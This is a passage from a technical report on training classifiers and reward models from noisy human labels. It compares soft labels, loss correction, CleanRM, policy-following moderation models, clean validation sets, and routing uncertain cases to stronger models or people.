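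Such a check can expose systematic errors too, if the case file contains the evidence against them. It would also flag legitimate conventions that the outside model doesn't know, so a person who knows the office's rules has to make the final decision. The outside model must also be good at the task. On a harder test of reasoning, mathematics and coding, Jev and GPT-6 disagreed on 69 of the re-judged items, and the reviewer sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with Jev on one.

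### Training on the spread of answers

Where competent reviewers really do disagree, there may be no wrong label to find. The office can then train on the share of reviewers who chose each option, known as a soft label. If two of three reviewers approved a claim, the target is 0.67 for "approve" and 0.33 for "reject", and the loss is

$$-\tfrac23\ln p_{\text{approve}}-\tfrac13\ln p_{\text{reject}}$$

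If two of three reviewers label a case 1, the cross-entropy loss for a soft label of 2/3 equals the average loss over three separate rows, one for each decision. An office that keeps a row for each reviewer's decision therefore already trains on their disagreement. A majority vote would set the target to 1 and teach the model that the case was clear. Soft labels average out random differences between reviewers and preserve real disagreement, but they also reproduce any bias that the reviewers share.

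In *More Human, More Efficient*, Wang and Lee (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter evaluator in roughly this way. Seven small models answered 97 questions about the Singapore Prison Service. Experts scored every answer twice on six criteria, and the researchers kept both sets of scores. The evaluator's agreement with the experts was 0.58 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that handles graded scores, compared with 0.25 for the best commercial language model.

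The trial is weak evidence for soft labels, despite the large gap over the commercial models. Wang and Lee didn't train a second model on a single agreed score, so it is unclear whether keeping both scores helped. They also created paraphrased copies of the training prompts before splitting the data, so near-copies of the same answer could appear in both the training and test sets. Without the paraphrases and other variations, agreement was only 0.43 to 0.44.

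### Correcting the loss

If the office knows how often reviewers err, it can leave the labels alone and change the loss. In the moderation example, reviewers miss a violation with probability $\rho_+$ and raise a false alarm with probability $\rho_-$. Let $\ell(\text{yes})$ and $\ell(\text{no})$ be the ordinary losses for the two labels. The corrected losses are

$$\tilde\ell(\text{yes})=\frac{(1-\rho_-)\,\ell(\text{yes})-\rho_+\,\ell(\text{no})}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-},\qquad \tilde\ell(\text{no})=\frac{(1-\rho_+)\,\ell(\text{no})-\rho_-\,\ell(\text{yes})}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}$$

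If a model gives a post a 0.70 probability of breaking the rules, the ordinary loss is 0.357 for a "yes" label and 1.204 for a "no" label. If reviewers miss 40% of violations and never raise a false alarm, the corrected loss for "no" is still 1.204, but for "yes" it falls to (0.357 − 0.4 × 1.204)/0.6, or −0.208. This reduction offsets the violations that reviewers miss. Reviewers label a true violation "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time, so its average corrected loss is 0.6 × (−0.208) + 0.4 × 1.204 = 0.357, the same as the ordinary loss with a correct label.

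With more than two options, the error rates form a table called a noise matrix. The correction handles both random errors and a habit of favouring one answer, provided that the rates are right and the same for every case. For a yes-or-no question with plenty of data, it then has the same effect as moving the cut-off. It also makes training less stable as the error rates rise. With 45% errors in both directions, the formula divides by 0.1, which magnifies chance differences between rows tenfold.

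Zhu tested a different form of correction, which passes the model's predictions through the noise matrix before comparing them with the labels. It made little difference, even with the true matrix. Without any correction, BERT lost only about 10% accuracy when 70% of its labels were wrong at random, as long as training stopped early, so there was little to correct. On the Hausa texts, BERT lost up to 35%, but the best of the four methods beat plain training by less than 1.5%. A single matrix can't describe errors that depend on the words in the text.

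### A few clean labels for case-dependent errors

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, estimate separate error rates for every case with the help of a few clean labels. They train a second small network that reads a case $x$ and predicts $\rho_+(x)$ and $\rho_-(x)$. With a recorded label $r$ of 1 or 0, these rates give an estimate of the true label:

$$\hat r=\frac{r-\rho_-(x)}{1-\rho_+(x)-\rho_-(x)}$$

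Training adjusts the network until the estimated labels resemble the clean labels on similar cases. Optimal transport measures how far apart the two sets are by finding the pairing with the smallest total difference in cases and labels. The reward model then trains with the corrected loss above, using the rates predicted for each case.

The researchers tested this on three public datasets of chatbot answers scored by people, language models or both. They kept 5% of the training labels clean and corrupted the rest. The table gives R², the share of the variation in clean test labels that the model explains. A negative value means the model did worse than always predicting the average.

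| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| SelectiveRM, without clean labels | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef, the best earlier method with clean labels | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all cases | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

The fourth row is probably the most useful for an office. It shows the results of using the full method's corrected loss with a single assumed error rate. This version loses nearly half of the full method's benefit on HelpSteer and more than half on the other two datasets, so estimating where errors occur evidently adds a great deal to correcting for their average rate.

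All the noise was injected. A model trained on the clean labels assigned each case a probability, and the chance of a wrong label in that case depended on it. Errors caused by a supervisor's working hours or a flag on the screen may be harder to recognise from the text than these injected errors. The "clean" labels were the datasets' own, and an automatic tool had flagged 1.4% to 6.1% of the labels in these three datasets as possible errors. CleanRM also had a higher average absolute error than several older methods, for example 0.163 on HelpSteer against 0.076 for the best of them.

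The main comparison doesn't include a model trained only on the clean 5%. This is a serious omission because the trials of clean validation sets below show that such simple baselines have beaten elaborate methods. Still, CleanRM is one of the few corrections designed for case-dependent noise, and it could reduce an office's systematic errors if the clean labels came from people outside the usual workflow. If the same reviewers supplied them under the same conditions, the method would treat their shared habits as correct.

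### Taking process fields out of the input

Deleting the hour, the reviewer's team or the software's flag from every row is easy and stops the model from using that field directly, but it doesn't reduce random errors. Other fields may also still reveal the deleted one, as the page layout revealed the hidden authors in the conference data. An engineer can check for this by training a simple classifier to predict the deleted field from the remaining fields.

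If the field is still predictable, it may be better to keep it during training and neutralise it later. In the moderation example with 50% copying, a perfectly fitted model that sees the flag gives these probabilities that reviewers recorded a violation:

| Post | Flagged "likely violation" | Flagged "likely fine" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Harmless | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

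Running the model once with each flag and averaging the answers puts every violation above 0.50 and every harmless post below it. This removes the systematic error without new labels, but the office has to know which field causes it. The training data also need enough posts on which the flag and the content disagree, and only 5% do in this example. If a field decides every label, as the 20-yuan threshold does, the model has no examples from which to learn how to judge such posts.

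### Giving the model the written policy

A model that is given the policy with each case doesn't have to learn the rules from past decisions, so it needn't inherit the office's random or systematic errors. It can still pick up errors from whoever labels its training data. When a rule changes, the office edits the policy instead of retraining the model. The model will miss any convention that the policy leaves out, which may be why optimised questions did less well than LoRA on a large model in Šuppa and Kopčan's trials.

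Chakrabarti and colleagues built CoPE, a 9-billion-parameter model, to follow whichever policy it receives. They wrote strict and lenient policies on seven subjects, such as hate speech and drug sales, and labelled the same texts under each policy. Because the right label changes with the policy, the model can't succeed by learning what hate speech usually looks like. The test texts and policy variants were absent from training. The table gives F1 scores in per cent.

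| Test | CoPE, 9B | GPT-4o | LlamaGuard3, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, own test | 91 | 87 | 74 |
| Toxic speech, own test | 90 | 75 | – |
| Harassment, own test | 73 | 30 | – |
| Hate speech, external dataset | 84 | 84 | 83 |

CoPE's lead disappears on the external dataset. The team's tests used its own policies and labelling process, which may have favoured its model, and both lead authors work for the company that released it. The method also needs policies clear enough for independent readers to agree almost completely, which would rule out questions such as whether an email needs a reply.

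A specialised model's verdicts may also depend little on the policy it is given. *LPG* (2026) tested this by taking unsafe cases and deleting from the policy only the rule that each case broke, so that the right answer became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a general model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model built for reading policies, did so in only 36%. It had apparently learned a fixed standard for what is unsafe, so an office that relaxed a rule would often still get the old decisions.

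One remedy is to train on edited rules. *SingGuard* (2026) used a language model to broaden, narrow or add exceptions to existing rules, then recomputed the label of the same content under each new version. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) applies the idea to testing by pairing two policies that require opposite verdicts on one image and giving credit only if the model gets both right. A model that gives the same verdict under both policies is right on exactly one of each pair, so it would have 50% ordinary accuracy but a paired score of zero.

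The best evidence from real posts comes from the social network Bluesky. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* uses 4,000 posts that researchers labelled by hand under Bluesky's policy. On a random sample of 1,000, the best model that read the full policy reached an F1 of 0.60, against 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved how often models flagged posts and raised F1 by up to 25%. Llama Guard, a specialised safety model, scored 0.14, while the general model it was built on scored 0.44. Giving Llama Guard the full policy didn't close the gap. Only 27 of the 1,000 random posts broke the rules, so these F1 scores depend on a few posts.

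Even models that do read policies make many mistakes when several apply at once. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference labels for every policy supplied, and its two models met this standard on 46.3% and 43.6% of inputs. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that rewording a policy without changing its meaning still altered verdicts, and that the model most stable under one policy was the least stable under another. An office should therefore rerun old cases after any edit to its policy, even one that changes only the wording.

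*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the policy in a library of past cases instead of in written rules. Software finds the most similar precedents and takes a vote over their labels. The office changes the policy by relabelling precedents. On one dataset, precision and recall reached 86.8% and 90.1% under two policy settings. A wrong precedent can skew the vote, but someone can find and correct it.

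### Choosing models with clean labels

An office that tries several of these remedies can pick the wrong model if its validation labels are noisy. Zhu tested five training methods on eight English datasets whose training labels came from automatic rules. When Zhu used correct labels to choose settings and decide when to stop training, every method clearly improved on the rules. When Zhu used labels from the same rules instead, the methods barely beat the rules, and the selected models did no better than models with randomly chosen settings.

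When label errors were random, Zhu could use noisy validation labels to decide when to stop training. Theory predicts this difference between random and systematic errors, since random errors lower every model's score in much the same way, while systematic errors raise the scores of models that reproduce them. In the moderation example with 40% copying, about 8,400 test posts were needed for a model that judged content perfectly to reliably outscore one that repeated the flag. With correct labels, 59 random posts are enough, because there is a 95% chance that the flag is wrong on at least one of them.

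Clean labels may help even more in training. Zhu found that a model trained only on the clean validation set beat all the elaborate methods for noisy labels in almost every comparison. On most datasets, about ten clean examples per class were enough for this. The best simple recipe was to train on the noisy labels first and then on the clean ones. Even with only five clean examples per class, the elaborate methods barely beat this recipe when they too were trained further on the clean labels. The label errors in these experiments came from rules, and reviewers' labels are probably more informative than rule-made ones, so an office shouldn't discard its old decisions on this evidence. But it should include both simple recipes in any trial of a complicated one, and keep some clean labels out of training for the final test.

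The choice of which cases get clean labels also matters. Holding out the newest month can expose a changed rule or a product that reviewers hadn't seen before. Neither this nor holding out a whole team can reveal a systematic error that every team has made all along, so independent reviewers should judge a sample of the held-out cases without seeing the recorded decisions. Random errors in those decisions matter less, since they mostly make the comparison less precise.

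### Passing uncertain cases on

The last remedy leaves the model unchanged and lets it decide only the cases where it is confident. A stronger model or a person decides the rest. Li and colleagues tested this with Jev and GPT-6 on the task of picking the better of two answers. Jev's verdict stood if its confidence reached a threshold, which was 0.90 in the first two rows of the table and higher in the third.

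| Test | Jev alone | GPT-6 alone | Combined | Sent to GPT-6 | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 1,340 pairs | 92.8% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench, 270 pairs | 81.3% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 65% | 67% |
| Two new sources, 570 pairs | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 76% |

The combination came within a percentage point of GPT-6's accuracy or exceeded it each time, but the saving shrank as the cases got harder. The combination also removed most of the unstable decisions. Reversing the order of the two answers changed Jev's verdict on 95 of 1,850 pairs, and Jev's confidence had been below 0.90 on 92 of those.

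Setting the threshold requires labelled cases of the same kind, and this trial used about 100. Suppose that, on 100 cases, the combination gets two wrong that the stronger model would have got right, and corrects none of the stronger model's errors. The measured loss is 2 points, but the lower bound is −0.02 − 1.645 × 0.14/√100, a loss of 4.3 points. An office that will accept a loss of 2 points should therefore choose a stricter threshold. Using this lower bound cut the risk of losing more than 2 points from about 45% to about 5%.

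Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, found a similar pattern with a newer version of Jev and another decision model. On a test of instruction following, sending 17% of cases to Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same accuracy as sending it every case, 91.7%. But confidence scores were worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones for Kev-4B, a small open model closer to what an office might fine-tune. The chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one was 63% to 81% for Kev-4B, against 71% to 90% for the two stronger models.

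Passing on uncertain cases catches errors the model makes when it is unsure, whatever their cause, but not errors it makes confidently. Li and colleagues saw such confident errors when the worse answer in a pair was more elaborately written. Among verdicts with confidence between 0.90 and 0.95, Jev was wrong on 17% of these pairs, compared with 5% when the two answers had the same style. On open-ended answers with no reference text, its average confidence was 0.91 but its accuracy was 53.5%, and no confidence threshold could have separated its correct verdicts from its wrong ones.

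A learned artefact can produce the same confidence. If the software approved every claim for cheap goods from clean accounts, all such rows have the same label, and a fine-tuned model will give "approve" a probability near 1. It will never abstain on a 15-yuan claim from such an account, even if the goods arrived intact, because "approve" almost certainly matches the recorded label. The model's confidence measures how consistently the office made a decision, and in this example the office consistently approved claims it should have rejected.

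An inconsistent artefact is easier to catch with a confidence threshold. When reviewers copy the flag on half of the posts, a perfectly fitted model has a confidence of only 0.55 where flag and content conflict, so a threshold of 0.90 would send all of those posts to a person. Its confidence on them exceeds 0.90 only when reviewers copy the flag on more than 89% of posts. Random label errors make the model under-confident, so it can send a person cases that it would have decided correctly.

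Some systems choose which cases to pass on by subject instead of by confidence. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, the company uses small, fast classifiers to find content about sensitive areas such as biology and self-harm, and a larger model to review that content by reasoning from a written policy. The small model only has to recognise the subject, so its confidence about the verdict doesn't matter. A refund office could also choose cases without relying on the model's confidence, by sending a random share of all cheap claims to a person. That person would need to judge the goods without seeing the model's answer or the price.
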